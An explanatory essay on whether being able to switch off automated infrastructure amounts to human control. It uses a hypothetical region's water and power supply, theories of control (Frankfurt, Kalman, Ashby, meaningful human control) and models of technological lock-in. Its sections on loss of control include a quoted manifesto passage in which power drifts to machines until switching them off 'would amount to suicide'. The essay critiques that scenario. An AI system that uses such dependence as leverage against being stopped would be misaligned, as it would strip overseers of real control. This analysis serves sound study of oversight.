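# Does the ability to switch off automated systems show that humans control them?

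## What does it mean to be able to stop a system but not go back?

Automated infrastructure delivers a service such as electricity, water or freight with little or no human labour day to day. Its builders usually include a way to stop it, such as a circuit breaker, an emergency stop or a command that shuts down the software. Writers on technology have disagreed for more than a century about whether this gives people control. Some hold that people control whatever they can switch off. Others think a society can lose control of a system it can still switch off, because nobody remembers how to provide the service without the machines.

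In a hypothetical region, automated systems run the entire water and electricity supply. Software sets the pumps, doses the treatment chemicals, opens and closes the valves, and matches the power stations' output to demand. Officials have a working off switch. But the last trained operators have retired, contractors have replaced the hand-turned valves with motorised ones, and nobody kept the paper procedures. If the officials press the switch, everything halts. The water in the tanks starts to run down, and the region has nobody who knows how to run the pumping station. Each outage also makes the other harder to repair, since the pumps, for example, need electricity.

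Do those officials control the region's water and electricity?

### Stopping, steering, restoring, replacing

The question is hard to answer as it stands because "control" can mean at least four different abilities. The switch gives the officials the ability to stop the system, whatever happens afterward.

Steering a system means changing what it does without halting it. Suppose someone once configured the software to cut the pressure in one hilly district to keep it up everywhere else, and the officials think this is unfair. They want to change only that allocation, but with a switch that has two positions, they can only accept the low pressure or cut off everybody.

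The ability to restore is the ability to return to running the service by human work, at a usable level and in time. Human work means that people make the operating decisions and carry them out, with simple tools such as a wrench or a telephone if needed. If volunteers got one pump going after two months, the region would still have lacked the ability to restore, because one pump is too little service and two months is too long. Turning the same system back on doesn't count either. It ends the outage, but it also brings back whatever problem led officials to stop the system, such as poisoned water.

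The ability to replace a system means being able to move the service to a different one, which may also be automated. A region that kept a rival supplier's tested software in reserve could replace its current system even if no resident could run a pump. An off switch does not provide this ability. Someone must have bought the second system, checked that it works with the existing equipment and kept it up to date before it is needed.

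So the officials can have the first ability and none of the others. With a good console, they might also steer the supply for decades while gradually losing the ability to restore. Theories of control differ over which of these abilities people must have, and some of the historical disagreement arose because writers used one word for several of them.

### How a region ends up there

This arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it outright. The region stops training operators because it has little for them to do. With no operators, hand-turned valves look like a waste of money, so the next renovation removes them. The paper procedures then describe equipment that no longer exists. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices change which later choices are available or affordable.

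Lock-in is strong path dependence, in which leaving the present arrangement would impose a greater burden than those involved can or will bear. Irreversibility means that people cannot regain an earlier state, or that doing so would be too burdensome or slow to be practical.

The words "can or will" mean that lock-in can loosen if people change their minds. A bad scare, for example, might make voters willing to pay for operators they refused to pay for last year. Whether a region can go back also depends on how much time it has. Suppose it needs two years to train a crew and refit its valves, and its tanks hold four days of water. It can make the change, at some expense, if the automated system keeps running for those two years. If someone switches the system off first, the water will run out long before the crew is ready. Models of lock-in are meant to explain why each step towards that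 situation can seem sensible when people take it.

### Can people tear technology down at will?

Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist who had chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, clearly stated the confident view. In *Man and atom*, Seaborg and Corliss (1971) denied that technology is a juggernaut: "being a human construction it can be torn down, augmented and modified at will." The political theorist Langdon Winner quotes the line near the end of *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and calls the idea behind it "almost pure fantasy".

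Winner doubts that Seaborg wanted to tear anything down, but he thinks the idea explains why people feel sure they still control technology. They suppose that they could take it all apart at any time and build something better. Winner replies that, in practice, engineers and firms keep adding new parts and discard some older ones once they are obsolete, while everyone treats the rest as more or less permanent.

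Seaborg and Winner are partly discussing different claims. Seaborg's sentence has three verbs, and Winner accepts "augmented", since he says himself that people add things. "Modified" is a claim about steering, and "torn down" is a claim about stopping. Winner also reads rebuilding into the sentence, which is a claim about replacement, and he concedes in his remark about junked parts that replacement happens, though slowly and piece by piece. Neither man mentions going back to human labour. If "can" means physically able, Seaborg is right about the region, since it is described as having a working switch. But he gives no reason to believe his claim if "can" means able to act with consequences the residents would accept.

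Winner does have a reason for his side, earlier in the book. He borrows the medical term apraxia, the inability to make coordinated movements, for what happens to a large technical network when a significant link fails and the whole stops or falls into chaos. His examples include the blackout of 1965 on the US East Coast. The fear of such a breakdown, he argues, turns keeping every major system running into a moral duty, and makes tampering by non-experts look malicious. That fits the region well. Pressing the switch would cause the very disaster that everyone's job is to prevent, so an official who proposed even a short trial of it would sound reckless. (Winner himself goes on to suggest disconnecting some systems deliberately, as a way of learning about them.)

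He sometimes claims more than this supports. He writes that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are "not at liberty to change those systems in any way whatsoever." This is nearly circular, because he has already said that these people lack control. Without that assumption, the claim looks false, because residents could depend on the pumps for their lives and still change how they run every week through a competent water board.

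One can also reject Seaborg's picture without believing that technology runs itself. Winner quotes Harvey Brooks, a science adviser, who told a US Senate hearing in 1970 that the notion of technical progress as a largely autonomous development was only a partial truth, and called it sentimental and irrational. Brooks argued that people have no choice except to push forward, because the world is "already irrevocably committed to a technological culture". This is an odd sort of reassurance, because it rejects the pessimists' account but keeps their claim that there is no way back.

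### Servitude, limbs and six weeks

The argument that dependence cancels control is much older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, the future novelist, was living in New Zealand and sent a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" to the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper (reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were becoming more subservient to them by the day. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and argued that if anyone replied that this was impossible under present conditions, the reply would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

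Butler is half joking, but he treats the ability to go back as the test of who is master, and failing that test as proof of defeat. The test is severe because he demands a return to what he calls the primeval condition of the race. A society that could run its water supply by hand but didn't want to give up ploughs would fail it.

He also noticed that the dependence ran both ways, because the machines of 1863 needed people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors. Winner, writing more than a century later, sees a dependence that often runs only one way, and he objects to calling it interdependence. A household depends on the electricity company, but losing that household would barely affect the company. In the region, full automation has removed most of the mutual dependence. When a supply needs a hundred operators, they can bargain, refuse an order or work more slowly. Once it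 needs none, nearly the only leverage left is the switch, which a few officials hold.

Two years after the letter, Butler attacked his own argument. In "Lucubratio Ebria", which the same newspaper printed in July 1865, he calls it a mistake to regard machines as separate beings that will triumph over mankind, and describes them instead as extra limbs. A railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, and an umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain. This is still a good objection to the whole line of thought. A person who cannot manage without legs is not a slave to them, so depending on something does not by itself amount to being ruled by it. But legs go where their owner wants. The comparison works for machines that people can steer, and we can learn little from it about a supply that officials can only halt.

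Butler took a third position, or at least gave it to a fictional writer, in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The writer imagines humanity stripped of its machines, all knowledge of mechanical laws and all machine-made food, and concludes that people would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few miserable survivors. People who lost their machines but kept the knowledge could start rebuilding, which is why the region's missing operators may be a worse loss than its missing valves. In 1863, Butler had treated the impossibility of destroying the machines as proof that the war was over. The writer in *Erewhon* concludes only that people cannot destroy them all, and recommends destroying as many "as we can possibly dispense with". This makes dependence a matter of degree and something people can act on.

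Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, applied the argument to computers in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage Nicholas Carr quotes in *Eliza's world*, on his blog Rough Type, Weizenbaum argues that once people have built a computer thoroughly enough into a structure, they cannot remove it without fatally damaging the whole. He admits that this is nearly a tautology, but considers it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some human activities "may constitute an irreversible commitment."

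He then says that post-war society did not need the computer to survive, but that government, business and industry embraced it uncritically and so made it essential to the survival of society in the form it had helped to shape. Because he limits his claim to that form of society, it is much weaker than Butler's claim about six weeks. Removing the computers would certainly end the present way of organising society, but whether people would also die depends on what else they could do, and how fast.

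### "Would amount to suicide"

The best-known version of the argument reached many readers through *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quotes a long passage in which one line of thought ends with people so dependent on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide." The passage is from *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy had come across it in a partial preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The Washington Post had printed the manifesto, signed "FC", after its author threatened to send another bomb with intent to kill unless a newspaper published it. By then the authorities had implicated him in three murders and 16 bombings.

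The passage describes power shifting gradually to machines, without anyone handing it over or any machine seizing it. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Meanwhile, society grows more complicated, until the decisions needed to keep it running are too complex for anyone to make intelligently. At that point, according to the passage, the machines are in effective control, and people can't just turn them off.

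This combines several claims, most of which can be tested: whether the system supplies something people need to stay alive, how long the stocks last once it halts, and how much people could deliver by hand and how soon. "Suicide" may be a fair word for the region as described, if no outside help arrives, but it would be a wild exaggeration for a neighbouring region that could have water at street taps within two days. The answers should differ from one system to the next, and the passage offers no evidence about any system. The last step, from "people would not dare" to "the machines are in control", is of another kind. Even if halting the machines would be fatal, that step needs a further argument, which the passage does not give.

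The passage also allows for another outcome, in which only a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems. This is already the case in the region, where "people can switch it off" is true only of a handful of officials, and a resident who wants the supply stopped or left on has to persuade them.

Joy made a slightly different complaint, that the world was heading into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes." A reply from *The Invisible Future*, available on John Seely Brown's website, objects that Joy sees the juggernaut clearly but overlooks the broader social responses that might control it. This is a fair criticism of fatalism, but it doesn't solve the region's problem, which is that its officials have a working off switch but no way to carry on once they have used it.

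### Two answers

Whoever can stop a system has the final say over it. The pumps run only as long as the officials allow, and nothing in the software can override their decision to shut it down. Switching it off may have serious consequences, but people can choose to accept them, and they do when the situation is bad enough.

People who cannot live without a system do not have final control over it, even if they can switch it off. If officials can correct a water system only by cutting off everyone's water, they will tolerate a lot before doing so, and anyone who profits from how the system runs can count on that.

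## What must people be able to do to control a system?

Both answers depend on what control means, and the meaning varies by profession. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects several definitions. In one military definition, control is a commander's authority over some of the activities of subordinate organisations. In management, it is the process by which managers get the people they supervise to carry out a strategy. In control engineering, it means manipulating an input to make an output behave as desired.

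The region's officials easily pass the military test because nobody disputes their authority to press the switch. But that authority is of little use if pressing the switch never gets them what they want. Five other accounts of control address this problem, and the officials do better on some than on others.

### The driver who does nothing

The best philosophical support for the view that an off switch gives people control comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1978 essay "The Problem of Action". Frankfurt describes a driver coasting downhill who may never touch the controls because he is happy with the car's speed and direction. According to Frankfurt, the driver is still guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene and able to do so effectively.

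If Frankfurt is right, people can control a system for years without doing anything to it. Officials who watch the pumps run and see no reason to stop them seem much like Frankfurt's driver. It would be odd to claim that they gain control only when they press the switch.

Frankfurt also separates guidance from self-correction. Carter explains that Frankfurt counts behaviour as purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise throw it off course. The widening of a pupil as the light fades is purposive in this sense, but it isn't an action, because the person doesn't guide it. The region's software speeds up the pumps when demand rises, and the officials guide this no more than people guide their pupils. So they can't count the software's adjustments as their own guidance, and have to be able to intervene themselves.

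The coasting driver can steer, and if a child runs into the road, he can brake and then drive on. Suppose someone removes the steering wheel and fits a brake that locks permanently the first time he uses it. He can still stop for the child, but he can't follow a bend in the road. He can only stop before it, and then he is stuck on the hill. He can prevent some accidents, but it would be hard to say that he is guiding the car into town.

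Similarly, the officials' switch can stop harm that the system causes by running. If the treatment plant starts poisoning the water, switching off the pumps keeps more poison out of the pipes. But if half the pumps have failed, the switch can only stop the rest, and it can't fix the low pressure in the hilly district.

Frankfurt's driver must also be ready to act. An official who would never press the switch, whatever happened, is more like a passenger who happens to be sitting near a brake. (Whether other people would still fear the switch is a question about bargaining power, which depends on the alternatives each side has.)

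Frankfurt's own work raises a difficulty about why an unused ability should matter. In 1969 he published an influential counterexample to the Principle of Alternate Possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Di Nucci argues that this counterexample is incompatible with Frankfurt's 1978 guidance view, so one of them must be rejected. Anyone who defends the switch by pointing to the coasting driver has chosen the guidance view, and so has accepted that what people could do matters as well as what they actually do. It is then hard to dismiss all the things the officials could not do.

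### Which states can they reach?

Engineers use a more precise concept called controllability, which the textbook chapter *Introduction and definition of controllability* traces to Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960. Kalman, as quoted by Gilbert (1963), defines a system as controllable if someone can move it from any initial state to any desired state "in a finite length of time by some control action." According to the IEEE, an engineers' association, a system that is not controllable has modes or state variables that no input can influence.

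The quarrel over the hilly district makes a small example. Let x₁ be the water pressure on the hill and x₂ the pressure in the valley. The officials have one master control, u, which changes both pressures by the same amount each hour:

x₁(next hour) = x₁ + u

x₂(next hour) = x₂ + u

The officials can raise or lower the pressure as much as they like, but they can't change the difference x₁ − x₂, which is what people are complaining about. The standard mathematical test gives the same result. Engineers write such a system as x(next) = Ax + Bu, place the columns B and AB side by side, and check whether the resulting matrix has rank 2, the number of state variables. Here A is the identity matrix, so B and AB are the same column, (1, 1). The rank is therefore 1, and the system is not controllable. A second valve that affected only the hill would solve the problem.

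A diagram with four states can show the region's larger choices. Plan 1 is the present automated supply, plan 2 is an automated supply with a fairer allocation, "manual" means people run the pumps and valves, and "off" means nothing runs.

```
Full controller               Stop and restart only

plan 1 <---> plan 2           plan 1      plan 2
  ^  ^       ^  ^               ^
  |    \   /    |               |
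  |      X      |               |
  |    /   \    |               |
  v  v       v  v               v
 off  <---> manual             off        manual
```

A full controller can move the system from any state to any other, which makes twelve possible moves, while someone who can only stop and restart it has two. Restarting only brings back plan 1, so the officials can never reach plan 2, however many times they stop and restart the system. They lack the ability to steer, which is the move from plan 1 to plan 2, and the ability to restore, which is the moves into "manual".

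However, four states are too few by Kalman's own description of a state. Kalman (1963) describes a system's state as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. How the system reached that state doesn't matter. "Off with full tanks and a crew on call" and "off with empty tanks and no crew" are therefore different states, even if the control panel looks the same in both. The region's state changed when its last operators retired, although no gauge reading changed. It also keeps changing after the officials press the switch. The tanks drain, and if the electricity is off too, the officials may no longer be able to return even to plan 1.

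Kalman's definition is too strict a test of control over public services because it requires that every state be reachable. No water board can do that, and nobody would say that a board has lost control because it can't double the pressure overnight. The definition is also too lax, because it allows any finite length of time. A board that needed two years to restore supply could pass the test even if residents had only four days of water. Engineers partly solve the first problem with a weaker notion, output controllability, which requires that someone can steer the outputs to a target without having to steer the whole internal state. Most residents would probably settle for that, since they care about clean water at the tap and would not much mind whether a crew or a rival supplier's software was turning the valves.

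### Six disturbances, two responses

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a regulator, meaning whatever keeps a system within acceptable bounds, needs to counter disturbances that threaten to push the system out. Under his 1956 law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities, having too few responses limits how well a regulator can keep the system within those bounds.

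The simple form of the law applies when different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if the regulator always gave the same response. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With six disturbances and two responses, at least three outcomes remain.

The regulator has two responses for six disturbances, so it must use one response for at least three disturbances. By the condition, those three lead to different outcomes. Suppose response A turns disturbances 1 to 6 into outcomes a, b, c, d, e and f, and response B turns them into d, e, f, a, b and c. The regulator can use A for the first three disturbances and B for the others, which limits the outcomes to a, b and c. No choice of responses leaves fewer than three outcomes. To guarantee the same outcome every time, the regulator would need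 at least six responses.

The officials have two responses: leave the supply on or switch it off. They might face six disturbances: a poisoned intake, a burst main, a failed pump, a drought, a hard frost and a hot afternoon when everyone waters the garden. Ashby's condition doesn't hold here, because switching off the supply leads to dry taps whatever the disturbance. The officials can therefore reduce the number of outcomes to one, below Ashby's limit, by switching off the supply every time, but that outcome is the one everybody was trying to avoid.

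It is therefore more useful to check whether the officials have an acceptable response to each disturbance than to count outcomes. Switching off the system may be the right response to the poisoned intake, at least until the tanks run out. It is a very clumsy response to a burst main, because it leaves the whole region without water to save one street from flooding. It makes no sense as a response to the drought, the failed pump or the hot afternoon.

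The software has far more than two responses. It can send water round the burst main and slow the pumps in a drought, and while it works well the officials don't need to do either. Their own lack of responses matters when the software's plan is wrong or it has failed in a way nobody foresaw. If they switch it off then, they have no way to respond to the disturbances it used to handle.

Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A powerful heater may still leave a room cold in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Effective variety has to match the disturbances. Officials who would never press the switch have an effective variety of one. Timing can cause the same sort of failure. A thermostat that takes one reading a year will not keep a room warm, however good the heater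 is.

### Wanting something and getting it

Chin and colleagues' own definition starts from goals. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On their view, influence over things is not enough, because a farmer who can't cook goes hungry after a splendid harvest. Nor is it enough that the desired thing happens. The sun rises every morning whatever people do, so nobody controls the sunrise. (The switch does earn the officials something here, since they could at least stop the water.)

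They list four requirements for control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. People also need a working control loop, which means they can sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough variety in Ashby's sense, meaning enough different responses for the different situations they must handle. And if parts of the system pursue their own goals, those goals must fit well enough with the overall ones.

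The officials have trouble with all four. They can decide that the supply should stop or resume, but they can't replace the goal of keeping the hilly district's pressure low. Chin and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He may save the flight by changing his route, or save the holiday by changing his flight. If he insists on the original route, he can lose both. The officials may be willing to change their plan, but the software keeps following the old one and they have no way to enter a new one.

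The officials' control loop can fail before they reach the switch, because they have to notice that something is wrong in time to use it. With the operators gone, they may know only what the software displays, and a fault that corrupts the water treatment could also corrupt the display. They also have too few possible responses, which is the shortage of variety that Ashby's law describes. The fourth requirement fails in the hilly district, where the software still works toward an allocation that the officials now reject.

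The paper's most useful point for the region is that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company can get parcels delivered without deciding how its drivers steer. Chin and colleagues also discuss what Di Nucci calls the control paradox, which is that people may have to give up some control of small goals to keep control of a large one. This is a good argument for automation, because a region with hand-turned valves and an outage every month may have less control over its water than one where software does everything and the taps always run.

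The officials are in the opposite position to the shepherd, who controls the flock but not each sheep. They can reliably perform one low-level operation, stopping the pumps, but they can't reliably achieve the goal that the pumps serve, which is to keep the tap water safe even when the software goes wrong. Nobody will notice this lack of control as long as the software works.

The weakness of this definition is that officials could meet it by wanting very little. Chin and colleagues treat an entity as being in control in general when it sets only goals that it can reliably achieve, and they let whoever sets the goals decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". Officials who only ever aim to be able to halt the pumps will always succeed. The paper's second notion, being in control of a particular goal, avoids this problem because the goal is fixed before asking whether the people concerned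 have any system that would reliably achieve it. If the goal is safe water during a software failure, the region has no such system.

### Reasons and responsibility

The last account comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. In Liu and Xu's view, people must have the right to operate a system, understand it, be able to intervene in it, and be answerable for what it does.

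In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. They first argue that a human presence is not enough, borrowing the example of a person whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". This person affects what happens, but may lack the information or the options to affect it in any way that matters.

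The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Tracking therefore depends on how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an algorithm that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

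A water supply can also please its officials by accident. It tracks their reasons only if it would change when those reasons changed. If the officials came to believe that the hilly district deserved more pressure, they could not raise it with only a switch, because a switch lets them act only on their judgement about whether the supply should run at all.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the relevant reasons can be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator's. So a water supply that reliably followed a public law on water quality and fair allocation could satisfy the tracking condition even if local officials had no switch. Stopping the machine plays a small part in their discussion. They repeat a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of six things a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. These include whether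 staff could deactivate it immediately, the operators' training and the enemy's chances of tampering with the software.

To meet the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for the system. The condition fails, for example, if programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The region could easily end up like that, with engineers at the contractor who understand the software but think of the water supply as the officials' business, and officials who know they will get the blame but have little idea what the third day without pumps would be like.

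Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier act or omission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot who neglects to check the aircraft's systems before entering the cockpit and later finds himself "locked-in", unable to do what he must to avoid a collision. He may still be morally responsible because he skipped the check. By the same reasoning, whoever let the region's last crew retire without successors may be responsible for a water shortage ten years later.

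But the locked-in pilot does not control the aircraft when it matters. Finding someone responsible for a disaster doesn't establish that anyone could have stopped it once it had begun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognize this danger and insist that tracing is for more than finding someone to blame. They want people along the chain to be able and motivated to prevent the harm. In the region's case, those people would have had to act before the operators left.

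### Lifts and aircraft

Much of the case against treating an off switch as proof of control depends on what happens after the machine stops, and for some machines very little happens. A system has a safe off state if it can be stopped in a condition where it does no serious harm. A lift usually has one. When someone presses the stop button, the brake holds the car in the shaft, and the passengers wait until a technician lets them out. Almost any fault in a lift is less dangerous once the lift stands still, so an on/off switch provides nearly all the control that safety requires.

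The computers that move an aircraft's control surfaces have no safe "off" state while the aircraft is in the air. If a pilot shut them all down at cruising height, the aircraft would still be in flight and need controlling. Pilots can, however, disconnect the autopilot when they don't like what it is doing. They can do so safely because they know how to fly, so the usefulness of the autopilot's off switch depends on the skill of the person who takes over.

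Even the lift depends on people more than it first appears. Someone has to free the passengers, and everyone else has to use the stairs as a manual fallback. If every lift in a hospital stopped for a week, the stairs would not be enough for patients in beds. Whether an off state is safe therefore depends on how long it lasts. The region's water supply has a fairly safe off state for just under four days. Its electricity supply may have almost no safe off state, because the lights go out at once and some people depend on medical equipment at home.

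Engineers can lengthen that time with larger tanks, batteries or gravity-fed street taps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar suggestion about self-driving cars. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, planners can give the car a separate lane, which gives people more control by simplifying its surroundings. If its tanks held a month of water, the region could use even a crude switch with some confidence, because a month might be long enough to borrow engineers from a neighbouring region.

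A safe off state would improve the officials' position more under some accounts of control than under others. Stopping the system would become an effective intervention in Frankfurt's sense and an acceptable response to many more of Ashby's disturbances. But a safe off state would add no moves to the four-state diagram and would not help anyone understand the software.

| Account | What people must be able to do | Officials who have only the switch |
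|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's guidance | Stand ready to intervene, and do so effectively | In control of harms that stopping would end, if they are willing to press it |
| Controllability | Move the system from any state to any other | Not in control: they can reach "off" and plan 1, but not plan 2 or "manual" |
| Ashby's law | Have enough different responses for the disturbances they face | Not in control, unless "off" is acceptable for nearly every disturbance |
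| Chin and colleagues | Set attainable goals, change them, and reliably achieve them | In control of stopping the supply, but not of keeping safe water at the taps |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Have the system follow relevant human reasons, with someone who understands it and answers for it | The switch settles neither condition, and other people may meet both |

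## Why does the way back to manual operation close?

The region's officials can't switch the water supply to manual operation, though their predecessors could. This option may have disappeared without anyone deciding to remove it. The economist Brian Arthur modelled how a whole population can end up with one technology when each member simply chooses the best option available at the time. He set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the well-known version in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

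People with worn-out equipment arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Half have a taste for one and half for the other. Both technologies show increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Each newcomer counts how many earlier arrivals chose each technology, takes whichever now benefits them more, and keeps it.

Suppose the arrivals are towns choosing how to run their pumps. Automation improves with use, since engineers learn from every installation. Manual operation has increasing returns too, because towns that work by hand can lend each other crews, share a training school and keep a maker of hand-turned valves in business. With invented numbers, a town that prefers manual operation gets:

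automated: 6 + 0.5 × (others already automated)

manual: 10 + 0.5 × (others already manual)

If no town has chosen yet, this town picks manual operation, which it values at 10, over automation, which it values at 6. It picks automation only when 6 + 0.5a is greater than 10 + 0.5m, where a and m are the numbers of automated and manual towns. That happens when automated towns outnumber manual ones by more than 8. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, gives this threshold as the difference in taste divided by the gain from each extra user, here 4 divided by 0.5.

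The other kind of town has the opposite preferences. As long as neither technology leads by more than eight, every town follows its own preference, so each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. Eventually one technology leads by more than eight. Every later town then picks the leader, even if it would have preferred the other, and so widens the lead.

Early luck strongly affects which technology locks in. If towns settle ties by their own taste, a technology locks in when its lead reaches nine. When the two start level, each has an even chance. If the first three towns happen to prefer automation, its chance rises to two in three, because automation is then 6 steps from locking in and manual operation is 12. Arthur calls such chance events "small events" and argues that they don't average out under increasing returns.

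### Forty towns that want to go back

Adopters in Arthur's model never switch, so we have to extend it a little to ask about going back. Suppose forty towns prefer manual operation but have all ended up automated. Each gets 6 from automation itself and 19.5 from the 39 other towns using it, for a total of 25.5. A town that goes back alone gets 10, but if all forty went back together, each would get 10 + 19.5 = 29.5.

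| Towns that have gone back | Each manual town gets | Each automated town gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 16 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 17 | 18 | 17 |
| 33 | 26 | 9 |
| 40 | 29.5 | – |

So no town gains by returning to manual operation alone, and economists would call this situation a Nash equilibrium. It is not Pareto-efficient, because every town would be better off if they all returned together. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of online notes, describes lock-in in the same terms.

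In the middle of the table, sixteen towns have gone back to manual operation. A seventeenth then gains by following them, and the rest follow of their own accord. But at that point all forty towns are getting 17.5, far less than they had before anyone moved. A council that started the return would have to defend it to voters just when it had made everybody worse off.

A government could pay towns to return to manual operation. A payment of 15 per town would bring none back, because the first to return would get 25, including the payment, and it already has 25.5. A payment of 16 would bring back all forty, one after another, and the government could then stop paying. Arthur makes the same point about subsidies in general, that small ones don't revive the excluded technology while large ones drive out the dominant one.

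The example assumes that the towns prefer manual operation, which real towns often wouldn't. If automation is cheaper and better on every ordinary day, the forty towns are right to use it on those days. But they have given up a kind of insurance that would help them only when the software fails or starts doing something they object to. The example also assumes that each town decides separately. A single water board that owned all the pumping stations could return them to manual operation in the same week, if it had the staff to run them.

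### Typewriters

The most famous case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), a Milwaukee printer called Christopher Sholes spent six years from 1867 improving a writing machine whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. He kept rearranging the keys to reduce the jams and arrived at something close to QWERTY. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

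By then inventors had found ways to build typewriters that didn't jam like this. Some came with a rival "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines started offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation is that touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and people learned it on Remington's layout. Offices wanted the keyboard that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same one. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew.

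QWERTY stayed in use because there were many trained typists and they stayed in work. Trained pump operators would have kept manual operation going in much the same way, but the region let them retire.

David also mentions a switch on the Apple IIc computer that instantly changed the keyboard from QWERTY to the rival layout patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey in 1932. He doubted that people would use it often. The example bears on off switches because the switch worked, but a QWERTY typist who pressed it would have been unable to type.

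David thinks QWERTY was a mistake. He reports US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed of the Dvorak layout would have repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis challenged this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) told a wider public that the evidence "has been cooked". If Dvorak's layout was never much better, QWERTY shows that a standard can last a long time, but not that choosing it was a mistake. David had already written that his story was only an illustration, and that how much of the world works this way was an open question.

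### Three kinds of path dependence

The argument about typewriters became confusing partly because people used "path dependence" to mean both a harmless fact and a serious failure. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Somebody who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life, and might never have had a reason to prefer the right. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than some alternative, and people may regret it, but nobody could have known that when they made it. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, where people fail to adopt a better arrangement even though somebody knew, or could have found out, that it was feasible. This includes cases like the forty towns, where everyone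 would benefit from changing together but they don't do it.

Liebowitz and Margolis use video recorders to show how one piece of history can support any of the three claims. If the VHS and Beta formats were equally good, VHS's victory was first-degree. If Beta later proved better in ways no buyer could have foreseen, it was second-degree. It would have been third-degree if most buyers preferred Beta from the start but each wrongly thought the others wanted VHS. By their own account, none of the three claims is needed to explain why VHS won. Its bigger cassette held more tape and recorded for longer. Within months of the launch of a four-hour machine in 1977, VHS was outselling Beta in the United States.

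Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because whoever can see the better option can usually make money by organising the switch. Their example is a piece of land that would be the best place for an industry if enough firms moved there. Its owner can offer the first firms cheap rents and recover the money from later arrivals. Similarly, an organiser could get each of the forty towns to sign a promise to return to manual operation if the other 39 did, since going back is worth 4 to each town, or 160 altogether. If arranging the switch would cost more than it gained, they would say there was no error to correct.

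But foresight helps less than they suggest. They are right that if adopters can see all the payoffs, everyone choosing the better technology is a Nash equilibrium, but in the forty towns, everyone choosing the worse one is also an equilibrium. Which one happens depends on what each town expects the others to do. Arthur concludes that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in more likely. The land example also relies on an owner who can collect the gains, and nobody owns manual operation the way a firm can own a video format.

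David later answered in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy implications are subtler than his critics had assumed. He also suggested that economists who resisted the idea of path dependence were themselves in a form of lock-in.

The off-switch problem requires only first-degree path dependence, not third-degree. As long as going back is expensive or slow, a region can lose the ability to restore manual operation even if giving it up was no mistake. Suppose the region gave up manual operation after a careful and correct calculation. It would have as few operators as a region that lost them through carelessness, and its water would run out just as fast. The economists were arguing about whether markets make mistakes, so even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about keyboards and video recorders, the officials have no more options than before.

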